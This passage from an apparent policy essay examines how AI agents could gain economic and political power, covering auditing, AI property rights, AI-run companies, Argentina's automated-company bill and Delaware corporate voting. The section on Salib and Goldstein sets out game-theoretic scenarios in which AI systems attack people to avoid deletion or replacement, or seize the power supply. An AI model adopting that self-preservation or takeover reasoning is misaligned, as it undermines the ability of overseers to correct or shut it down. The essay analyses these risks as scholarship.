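The comparison with a constitution is weakest on motives. Judges and legislators defend the powers of their institutions partly because they care about their own positions. A lending agent may have no such ambition, and the bank that owns it already counts as one of the four actors. Treating the two separately could also help the bank blame its software, which the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to prevent. The proposal does not require shifting blame in this way, but any law based on it would need to name a person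 or company that pays for harm the agent causes. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors also limit their argument to liberal democracies with market economies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour several regulators over one, and want powerful AI to be widely available so that no small group controls it. They warn that if many services rely on one model, a flaw in it affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Wide availability also helps attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

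### Whether the rapid progress of 2026 changes the argument

In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing programs. But Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues accepted that the experiment added to the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

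They do not think such progress counts against their view. Their *Guide* argues that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, and even if AI learns to improve itself. A better model cannot by itself change a law or reorganise a hospital. The argument is consistent, but gains in capability can never refute it, so it has to be tested by how quickly organisations adopt AI and how much authority they give it.

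The evidence on adoption so far mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), he agrees with them about jobs. Economic growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

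Average adoption may still be a poor guide to political influence. If a finance ministry, four large banks and a social media company gave agents wide authority, that could matter more than the absence of agents from 100,000 restaurants. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Similarly, a lobbyist can use agents to send a ministry 50,000 different letters even if the ministry doesn't use agents itself.

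Adoption could also speed up. Factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors, but an agent that uses the same screen and software as an office worker requires fewer changes. AI Futures Project disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, and that some changes need many parties to agree. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. That is a good reason to expect delay in public services, but a new company with no old systems or staff to reorganise would face fewer of these obstacles.

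### Whether checks work when the checkers also use AI

Auditors and courts will probably need AI to keep up with the number of decisions AI makes. Suppose the bank's agent treats 2% of applicants wrongly and an auditor catches 90% of these errors. Then 0.2% of applicants, or one in 500, have an uncorrected error. If the auditor's software uses the same model as the bank's agent, it may miss the same errors the agent does and catch only 10% of them. Uncorrected errors would then affect 1.8% of applicants, nine times as many, although the audit might look just as thorough.

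Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems supervise more capable ones. In their reply to Thompson, they add that automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that these tools came to be used mainly for defence. Defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were protecting. An outside auditor has that advantage only if the law guarantees access to the bank's records and software. Using a different model and having people recheck a random sample would also help, but only for errors that people can still recognise.

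### Whether careful firms and states can survive competition

The example of the freight companies suggested that a firm which keeps people in charge will lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have long raced to cut safety costs, and that regulation has ended such races before, as in meatpacking and steamboats. Companies took risks because the losses from accidents fell on other people, and stopped when the law made the companies pay. Safety can also be good for business. Waymo, the most careful of four self-driving companies they compare, did better than Cruise and Uber, which both gave up.

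They apply similar reasoning to countries. An accident with civilian AI mainly harms the country that allowed it, so governments have less reason to compete by weakening safety rules. Countries had an arms race over nuclear weapons but not over nuclear power. They leave military AI out of their analysis, though military rivalry could put the most pressure on governments to remove people from decisions.

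The reply is convincing about accidents, but a loss of political influence may leave no clear evidence for regulators to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a case where regulators acted too slowly, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the platforms caused. It would be similarly hard to prove that a lending system was gradually weakening a government's critics.

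Kapoor and Narayanan's answer also requires governments that can act. In their 2026 reply, they write that decades of added procedures and veto points have made it hard for the American government to make policy. They had seen no concrete federal action even on audits and transparency, where people with different views of AI's dangers often agree.

They still prefer repairing the ordinary process to relying on emergency powers, which could let a government decide what software people may build and publish. They point to earlier American restrictions on encryption, which the government defended as a way to stop criminals from communicating in secret. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. This is an argument against sweeping restrictions on AI development, not against all early regulation. A review on the legal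 website Jotwell observes that the argument does not extend to laws about harms that AI is already causing.

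## The view that AI agents should own property and run companies

Most proposals for keeping people in charge of AI agents would deny the agents legal rights. A few scholars would instead give agents economic rights but not the vote, and Argentina's government wants the law to recognise companies that agents run. The most developed case for economic rights is Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which argues that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them.

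The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, since corporations have the same rights and nobody thinks a corporation feels anything. An AI system that owns property has something to lose, so a court can fine it in proportion to what it did. A system that owns nothing, and expects its owner to delete it anyway, has little reason to fear a penalty. Economic rights would still be worth something without the right to vote. Foreign companies and immigrants already have economic rights but no vote, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that trading stops being worthwhile, because the governments would lose the benefits of the trade.

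### Why both sides attack when AIs have no rights

Salib and Goldstein's argument is about AI that is roughly as capable as people, can predict what people will do, and has goals that partly conflict with its owner's. They consider the systems of early 2026 too weak for the argument to apply, since owners can turn them off. They also exclude any AI strong enough to defeat humanity at no risk to itself, because no law would restrain it.

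Suppose a company's AI system has goals that overlap with the company's by 40%, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The law lets the company delete the old system, and the police would help if the system resisted. A system that can foresee this has a reason to act against the company before it is replaced. The company has too little reason to be careful, because it keeps the gains from replacing the system while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

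In the model, all people are one player and all AI systems are another. Each can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting AI systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AI systems, it means anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers show how much each side gets.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
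| **People attack** | People 1,000, AIs 1,000 | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People ignore AIs** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | People 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Attacking is therefore better for people whatever the AIs do, and the same reasoning applies to the AIs. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

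The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size, and that order is an assumption. If a surprise attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer to leave the other alone if it expected the same in return, and peace could last without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

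### Why a right not to be deleted would not be enough

A law could forbid owners from deleting AI systems but give those systems no property. In Salib and Goldstein's version, people still make the AIs work for them but treat them less harshly, so the payoffs are 3,500 for people and 1,500 for the AIs. The AIs prefer obeying to going to war because war would get them only 1,000.

This peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 to people, they would have to give up more than 1,000 of it to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. They would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, so they would stop exploiting them. The AIs would then have a reason to attack, because attacking people who hold back pays more than peace.

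The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every protection they receive requires people to give something up. If people expected the AIs to grow stronger, they might prefer to break the promise and attack while they could still win.

### How property and contracts change the best choice

Trade can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who has received the goods does best by refusing to pay, and a seller who has been paid does best by keeping the goods. If both expect this, neither will trade. A court removes the incentive to cheat by making whoever cheats pay damages.

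People and AIs could not rely on a contract promising not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

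| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | People 1,000, AIs 1,000 | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People trade** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Contracts are of little use to an AI if its owner can confiscate what it earns, so it also needs property rights. Salib and Goldstein mention Portugal's Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused. Foreign merchants could not recover their loans from the accused and became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants. An AI also needs to be able to sue, since otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

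The calculation leaves out the possibility that trade might end. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, which is true only up to a point. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading stops for good, the expected total is 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, however many trades the two sides plan, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. If the chance of trade ending is 5% a year, each side must gain more than 250 a year for trade to be worth more than attacking, which takes about 83 trades. At 50% a year, it takes more than 830. An economy with billions of agents could easily manage that many, so the number of trades is a smaller problem than an AI that expects soon to have no use for trade. A known end date would be worse, because each side would want to attack just before the last trade and, expecting that, just before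 the one before it.

Even when trade pays more, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If peaceful trade is worth V to each side, trading is the better choice only if the probability that the other side will also trade is greater than

1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000).

When trade is worth 5,001, just above the value of a surprise attack, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. At 6,000 it must be 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting AIs rights would help create this trust by showing that people intended to trade. The law would be a weaker signal in a country where the next parliament could repeal it.

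They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but they all concern people, who cannot be copied and who need roughly the same things to survive. Trade has also failed to prevent major wars, including the First World War, before which Britain and Germany traded heavily.

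Robin Hanson, who wrote about the politics of emulated minds, thinks people should worry less about whether powerful machines share human values and more about whether they share human laws. He argues that machines with different goals would need property and contract law to keep peace among themselves, and that robbing people would weaken rules every machine relied on. Similarly, working people seldom seize the savings of the retired, although they could. Arbel and colleagues also expect AI-run companies that profit from trade to help stop one that breaks the law.

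Shared law protects people only if AI systems cannot easily exclude them from it. After the American Civil War, landowners in the South could rely on the courts to enforce contracts with one another while they denied former slaves much of the law's protection. AI systems might likewise keep their promises to each other and break their promises to people, if everyone understood that only promises between AI systems had to be kept.

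### Whether AIs would keep gaining from trade with people

Salib and Goldstein accept that their result holds only if AIs keep gaining from trade with people. At first people could sell chips, land and energy, but once they had sold these, they would mainly have their labour to offer.

People could go on selling their labour even after AI became better at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

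The example depends on Alice's time being limited. An AI can copy itself, so chips or energy are more likely to limit it. Suppose an hour on a specialised chip is worth $100 to an AI that is short of chips, and repairing its own servers would take an hour of chip time. If a person will do the job for $30 worth of electricity, the AI hires the person. But if the AI is short of energy, and could earn $200 with the energy needed to keep that person alive, it will do the repair itself. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

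Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that Betty would earn enough to live on, even though it explains why Alice might still hire her.

The destruction caused by war gives AIs a second reason to keep the peace. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side has an even chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. But if the AIs had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, they could expect about 90% from fighting and people about 5%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but only on terms that left people with between about 5% and 10% of resources. The model addresses how to prevent a war, but people could avoid one and still have very little influence.

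Rights could also make this imbalance worse. Salib and Goldstein describe how an AI that at first gained from peace might use its earnings to become so strong that it neither feared people nor needed them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not spend money on weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it would have to disclose its activities as public companies do. Courts would base penalties on how far an offence had helped the AI to escape control, since the offence might have caused no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any general right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private.

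They take no firm position on votes. Votes would let AIs claim a share of public spending at people's expense, but without votes, AIs would have to trust human governments not to tax their property away. They also propose a ban on buying political influence, which shows that they do not expect economic and political rights to stay separate by themselves.

The model also treats humans as a single player, which leaves out a conflict between people. An AI that could sell its work to anyone and keep the income would be worth much less to the company that built it. People in general might gain from a law giving AIs these rights, but AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

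### A company that AI runs and people own

In *How to Count AIs*, Salib, Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel propose AI-run companies called algorithmic corporations, or "A-corps". This arrangement is more cautious because people would have to own the companies. An agent would buy and sell in its company's name, and the company would own whatever the agent bought.

To set up a company run by an AI, a person would register it and disclose that they owned it. Any sale would take effect only once the new owner was on the public record. The AI manager would sign for the company with its digital certificate and could give other agents precisely limited powers. For example, one agent might be able to inspect a home network without changing it, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the signature before dealing with an agent. Only signed actions would bind the company, and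 they would do so even if the agent had exceeded its instructions. The signatures would also let investigators trace each action to the company and its owner.

The company would pay for any harm out of its own assets, so the owner could normally lose only what they had invested. If an owner put £10,000 into an A-corp that caused £1 million of damage, the victims would recover at most 1% from the company. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if they gave a company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. They would also consider removing the limit on owners' liability if it proved too generous.

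They doubt that everyone would register voluntarily, because people planning fraud prefer anonymous agents. The law might therefore have to penalise banks and online platforms that dealt with unregistered agents. A milder version would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

Human ownership also weakens the incentive Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have. An owner could take all the profit as dividends and leave nothing for the AI's own goals. *How to Count AIs* suggests owners might choose to pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some company assets as they wished. An AI that received one would control some wealth in practice, though the company would still legally own that wealth.

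### Whether A-corps would create an AI oligarchy

Successful A-corps might accumulate wealth until AIs controlled much of the economy. Arbel and his co-authors take this objection seriously, but they reply that without A-corps, much of the income from automated work may go to the few companies that develop AI. A government could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might also do less damage than taxes on wages, because people may work less when they are taxed more, while an AI may have no interest in leisure.

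They also point out that people would keep their political power. Voters could elect governments that banned A-corps from critical industries or let them grow only after they had proved trustworthy. Governments could also require developers to train AIs in different ways, so that the AIs managing different companies did not all share the same goals.

These answers are stronger on economics than on politics. Each remedy requires a government willing to act against rich companies, and the objection is that the government might not be willing. The point about leisure also applies only to the AI's effort, not to how much the owner chooses to invest.

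Calling the result an AI oligarchy would also be misleading as long as people owned the A-corps and kept track of what their managers did. The public register would at least show who the owners were.

### A company with no members

An AI agent might be able to control a company without any new law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company, or LLC, could operate with no human owner. The owners of an LLC, called members, can arrange its affairs largely by private agreement. In Bayern's example, a person forms an LLC, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company then has no owner, but it keeps its property and can still make contracts. An ordinary corporation would be harder to use this way, at least in Delaware, where the law requires directors to be human.

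Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would be most useful to criminals and terrorists. Nobody can imprison a company, and if it has no owner, there is no person to punish instead. It could also move its registration to another state or country if its current one tightened the rules. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this, because they compete for the fees and business that companies bring.

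One reply is that courts would not allow it. State laws commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern's plan works only if the company's private agreement can override that rule. A judge could reasonably decide that the legislature meant to give a company without members time to find a new one or close, not to let it run forever. This is a good reply, but a judge can rule on the question only if somebody brings a case.

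A registrar would be less likely to stop such a company. According to Arbel and colleagues, Delaware requires only the address of an LLC's registered office and the details of an agent who can receive legal papers. Many other states do not ask who owns an LLC either, and the federal government has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. So a registrar would have no way of noticing that the last member had left.

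A human might still control a company that has no members. Whoever could rewrite the program or switch off its servers would have that control, even if no record listed them as the company's owner.

### Argentina's automated companies

On 1 June 2026 Argentina's government sent the Senate a bill that would replace the country's 1972 company law, as elDiarioAR reported in *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. Article 14 defines an automated company as one that carries out its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation, according to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*. Any type of company could qualify.

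An official close to Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, gave elDiarioAR the example of a program that writes news articles. A newspaper could hire the program's company like any other supplier, and if an article caused harm, the company would pay for the harm out of its own assets. La Gaceta reported in *Milei busca regular las empresas de IA y blockchain* that the bill would also require such a company to include the word "automatizada" ("automated") in its name, so that customers would know it was automated.

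Under the bill, a program would not become a legal person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would still hold the rights, duties and property. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text would have allowed AI agents to fill every seat on the board of directors. The wider reform would let one person form any type of company, so a single owner could have hundreds of automated companies and no colleagues or employees.

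The government wants to attract business. The official told elDiarioAR that Argentina would be a pioneer in passing such a law nationally, and named Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands as places with similar rules. The newspaper pointed out that Wyoming and the Marshall Islands are also known for low taxes, and Wyoming for financial secrecy. The reform would also let companies settle internal disputes under foreign law. These details support LoPucki's concern that governments will compete to offer the easiest terms.

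On 24 June, Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee, saying there was no reason to think that such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill had raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until August, when the government's allies revived the committee debate despite continuing criticism (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

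That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that they wanted to change the bill so that every automated company had humans responsible for it. iProfesional reported this while the Senate was still debating the bill, and warned that the fully automated version might not be the one that passed.

Naming a responsible person would give victims somebody to sue, but it would not guarantee that the person understood or controlled the company. A lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year and is responsible for 500 automated companies could give each one an average of four hours a year. The rule would work better if it limited how many companies one person could represent, or required that person to have the power to stop the agents.

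A-corps would face stricter rules than those in the Argentine bill, as these reports describe it. Both proposals would make the company pay for harm, but an A-corp would also have a publicly recorded owner and a digital signature for every action.

### What American laws would allow

American states that have legislated on the subject have instead moved to stop AI agents from owning property, and some of their laws and bills also bar agents from running companies.

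| Measure | Status | Could an AI own property in its own name? | Could an AI run a company that people own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah personhood laws | In force | No | The laws do not forbid it |
| Tennessee personhood law | Probably passed in 2026 | No | The law probably does not forbid it |
| Delaware corporation law | In force | The law does not address this | Yes, but not as a director |
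| Oklahoma bill | Passed the House but did not become law | No | Yes, because it left company law unchanged |
| Missouri bill | Not law in March 2026 | No | Not as a manager or director |
| Ohio bill | Not among the laws that have passed | No | Not as a manager or director |

Current personhood laws would block Salib and Goldstein's main proposal. They leave more room for A-corps, automated companies like Argentina's and perhaps Bayern's company without members, because none of these requires the law to treat a program as a person. To prevent agents from building up wealth through companies, a state would have to regulate who may manage a company and require every company to have a human owner.

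The Missouri and Ohio bills deal with management, but a ban in one state might have limited effect. American states generally recognise companies formed in other states, and countries often recognise each other's. A company that put an AI in charge under the law of Wyoming or Argentina could still try to do business in Missouri, and Missouri would have to decide whether its ban applied to companies formed elsewhere.

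## Whether property turns into political influence

Several of these views assume that whoever owns wealth will gain power over governments, as the elite does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. How far this happens depends partly on what the law lets owners do. In most places, companies can spend money on politics but can't vote. The few Delaware towns that do let companies vote are a useful test of what happens when the law ties votes to property.

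### A town where companies vote

Fenwick Island is a Delaware beach town with about 400 full-time residents and 800 properties, according to WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’*. People who owned second homes there could already vote in town elections in 1953. Later, estate lawyers began advising owners to put their houses into trusts to spare their children a long court process and some tax. But people who live in a house held by a trust often no longer own it, so families began losing their votes. The mayor, Natalie Magdeburger, gave this account in *Did you know companies can vote in Delaware*, and said that business owners then asked for a vote too.

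In 2008 the state legislature changed the town's charter to give both groups what they wanted. Under the new rules, quoted in Town of Fenwick Island's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026), any trust, company or partnership formed in Delaware can register for one vote if it owns property in the town on 1 March before the election. The charter calls these owners "artificial entities", and each must use a notarised power of attorney to appoint an adult American citizen to cast its ballot.

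Spotlight Delaware (2026) lists four other small Delaware towns that let artificial entities vote for mayors or councils. The town's lawyers also cite laws in Arizona, Utah, West Virginia and Wyoming that let entities take part in some local elections tied to property.

At Fenwick's 2024 election, people cast 109 votes on behalf of entities. ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026), which the civil liberties group filed in its lawsuit against the town, puts that at about 23% of all ballots. Four candidates competed for three seats, and the last winner finished 55 votes ahead of the loser. Without the entity votes, the loser would have beaten the last winner only if the entities had favoured that winner by more than 55 votes. If each entity had supported just one of the two, that would have required a split of at least 83 to 26.

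Nobody has shown that they did. Most of the registered entities are trusts, and the people voting for family trusts may disagree with one another as much as other homeowners do. Many of them could have voted as individuals if they had kept their houses in their own names. The 109 votes are therefore weak evidence that companies control the town, but they show that a legislature can attach votes to property when the owners ask for it.

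The entities' share of registered voters is less clear. The ACLU counted 214 registered entities in October 2025 and put them at about 12% of the town's voters, which implies a total of nearly 1,800. Herships and Mulvey report that court documents give just over 900 registered voters, which would make the share about 24%. The 12% figure may come from dividing the 109 entities that voted by the 900 people and entities on the register. The entities' share of votes cast is better established and matters more for the result.

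### Whether one person can vote through several companies

Magdeburger and Spotlight Delaware both say each person can vote only once, even if they own several properties or businesses. The charter's wording is less definite. It limits a "voter" who owns two or more parcels, or who is both a resident and an owner, to one vote. But it also treats each entity as a voter, and the passages quoted in the court papers do not directly address a person who owns ten companies that each own a house.

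In 2019 it emerged that a developer in Newark, Delaware, had voted 31 times in a referendum through his companies, and the city then banned voting by artificial entities. Law Weekly's *ACLU Sues Over Corporate Voting Rights* reports no discernible effect on the result. Fenwick has far fewer voters than Newark, so 31 votes would count for much more there.

Fenwick's charter also doesn't limit how many entities can register through one property or set a minimum share that each must own, according to Delaware Public Media's *ACLU of Delaware's opening brief in case against Fenwick* (2026). Suppose a man buys one beach house and tells an AI agent to form 500 companies, each owning a five-hundredth of it. If each company costs $400 to form and keep for a year, he spends $200,000 on top of the price of the house. How many votes he gets depends on the rule.

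| Rule | Votes from one house owned by 500 companies |
|---|---|
| Only human beings can vote | None through the companies |
| Each property has one vote | 1 |
| Each company has one vote, but nobody can cast more than one ballot | Up to 500, if the owner can recruit that many adult citizens |
| Each company has one vote, and one person can cast them all | 500 |

About 470 people and entities voted in 2024. Under the last rule, the man could outvote all of them and choose every member of the council. Reversing the 55-vote margin would take 56 companies and cost $22,400. Software makes this cheaper by filling in the forms and keeping the accounts, but the scheme would also work with human clerks.

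The rule that each person can cast only one ballot is a real obstacle, because the owner could not get the votes through paperwork alone. He would have to recruit hundreds of people who were willing to help and keep quiet, and if the ballot was secret, he could not check that they had followed his instructions. The rule would be less effective against someone who needed only a few dozen votes and had a large family or staff.

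In a 1974 case cited in the town's brief, Delaware's Supreme Court rejected weighting votes by the assessed value of each voter's real estate, finding that it burdened the right to vote. Letting an unlimited number of companies vote would favor wealth in much the same way, although each vote would formally count equally.

Magdeburger doubts that large companies would bother to vote in the town, and asked why Microsoft would want a say in when its quiet hours begin. Her argument, in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, is that the prize is too small to be worth fighting for. The ACLU answers that the council has general powers of government, many of them unrelated to the interests of artificial entities. The prize would be larger in a town deciding whether to approve a billion-dollar data centre.

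### The ruling, the amendment and the pause

The ACLU sued in December 2025, arguing that entity votes weakened the votes of human beings and broke the Delaware constitution's promise of "free and equal" elections. Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the case on 26 May 2026. He found no claim that anybody had been kept from voting, and reasoned that the elections were equal because each person and each entity had one vote. He wrote that a small town controlled by faceless corporations or HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a frightening idea but "the stuff of science fiction".

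The judge's definition of equality does not address who can create voters. In the example of the 500 companies, every vote also counts the same, yet one man chooses the council. According to CoastTV, Karsnitz noted that the ACLU had not claimed that the entities voted together often enough to defeat the candidates human voters preferred. A court could therefore reach a different result if somebody produced evidence of such a bloc.

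The ruling also did not give companies a constitutional right to vote. The town's lawyers stress that they never asked for one and that the legislature extended the vote by statute.

The legislature has begun to take that vote away. House Bill 430 would amend the state constitution so that only natural persons (human beings) could vote in any election in the state. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in two consecutive General Assemblies, the two-year terms of the state legislature. The bill passed for the first time in June 2026, by 28 votes to 12 in the House and 15 to 6 in the Senate (Bouthier, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting*). Spotlight Delaware had reported that Democrats could not reach two thirds on their own, so the bill needed some Republican votes.

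Both sides cite the bill as evidence. The town argues that nobody would need to amend the constitution if it already banned entity voting. The ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026) replies that legislators often write existing rights into the constitution to protect them further, and quotes the bill's Senate sponsor, who said the bill would make an existing principle explicit.

The state Supreme Court heard the appeal in September, but on 13 November 2026 it paused the case to give the legislature time to act. Bouthier reports that the pause lasts until 30 June 2027. Fenwick cancelled its 2026 election because too few candidates stood, and its next one is due in August 2027. If the legislature approves the amendment again before that election, entities may have voted in Fenwick for the last time. But the ACLU warned in its brief that the legislature's second vote might not come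 until June 2028.

The ACLU also argues that a person who votes on behalf of a company or trust has a legal duty to serve its interests, so the vote belongs to the entity. An AI agent managing the company could decide which candidate would serve those interests and tell the person how to vote. Legally, the voter would still be an adult citizen with a notarised document. House Bill 430 would prevent this even if nobody could prove who had made the choice.

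### What companies can spend on elections

Companies that cannot vote can still spend money on politics. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit what corporations spend on their own political speech. The case began when a conservative group wanted to run television advertisements for its film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 presidential campaign, according to Straight Arrow News' *Delaware has 2.1M corporations. A judge is letting them vote*.

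The ruling covers independent spending, which a company does not coordinate with a candidate. A company still cannot give money directly to a candidate for Congress. But an appeals court ruled later in 2010 that donors could give unlimited amounts to groups that only spend independently. These groups, called super PACs, must publish their donors' names. Some nonprofit organisations can also pay for political advertisements, usually without naming their donors, so the public may not know which company funded them.

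It is unclear whether *Citizens United* would protect a company with no human owner. The majority described corporations as associations of citizens, which would not fit a company whose only member had resigned and left a program in charge. But the majority also relied on the public's interest in hearing political speech, whoever the speaker is. An AI-run company with human shareholders would have a much stronger claim because it would look like any other corporation.

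In another case, *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), two foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas challenged the law that barred them from giving money to campaigns. The court upheld the ban because foreign citizens are not part of the political community that governs itself through elections, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012. A legislature could use the same argument to exclude AI agents, but it would be harder to apply to an American shareholder who used an agent to choose where to spend the company's money.

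### The AI industry's campaign money

AI companies and investors have already used these rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC that prefers a single national AI policy to separate state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target in the 2026 midterm elections was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

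Anthropic funded the opposite side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards on AI. Meta funded its own super PACs, which concentrated on state elections.

The AI industry is therefore divided, whereas the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model acts as a single player. When two groups buy advertisements for opposing candidates, part of their spending cancels out. But Leading the Future's initial commitments were at least five times Anthropic's gift. And a political argument among AI companies still excludes people who cannot afford to join it.

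The number of winners a group supports is a poor measure of its influence. If it backs 20 candidates who each already have a 90% chance of winning, about 18 will win even if its money has no effect. The money can also have an effect when the group's candidate loses. A legislator who sees a colleague attacked with millions of dollars of advertisements may quietly drop a bill on AI, which won't show up in any election result. The advertisements don't have to mention AI, so voters may reject a candidate without objecting to the candidate's views on it.

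All of this money came from people and companies with their own interests in AI policy. These donations show that wealth from AI can enter politics, but the donors hold the influence it buys.

### Whether policy follows the wishes of the rich

Campaign spending would matter little if governments did what most voters wanted. The best-known test of whether they do is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

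Policies that middle-income people liked passed more often, but this connection almost disappeared when Gilens and Page compared policies with similar support from the rich and from interest groups. Support among the rich still mattered. A change passed about 18% of the time when only a fifth of them favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four fifths did. Interest groups also had an independent effect, which was larger for business groups than for groups with a mass membership.

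In *When Do the Rich Win?*, critics Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class were on the same side in about 90% of these cases. They were on opposite sides in only 185, and the rich got their way in 53% of those. The rich therefore won about 98 times and the middle class 87, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The two results can both be correct because they answer different questions. If rich and middle-income people both want a new highway and the government builds it, middle-income people get what they wanted, but the government might have built it even if they had opposed it. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence." The critics show that middle-income Americans do not usually lose to the rich, but not that the government would listen to middle-income Americans if the two groups disagreed more often.

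AI could make such disagreements more common. Most people, including many at the 90th percentile, live mainly on their wages, so they share an interest in policies that keep people employed. If wages became a tiny share of national income, as in Restrepo's model, people with a lot of capital would want very different taxes from people with almost none. The agreement that now protects middle-income voters might end, and 185 narrow disagreements from the late twentieth century are weak evidence of who would win then.

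The study also has limits that weaken both readings of it. A person at the 90th percentile may be a dentist or an engineer, so the results are weak evidence about billionaires. The data end eight years before *Citizens United*, so they cannot show the effects of unlimited corporate spending. All the measured preferences together explain only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed. Much of the rest may depend on things the study did not measure, such as who held office and how hard it was to pass any law.

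The evidence therefore suggests that property brings some political influence. Organised interests and well-off people seem to affect policy beyond their votes, but they are far from controlling it reliably. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's partial offset, in which the elite wins some of the time, better than it fits a democracy the rich have fully captured.

### Which routes an AI agent could use

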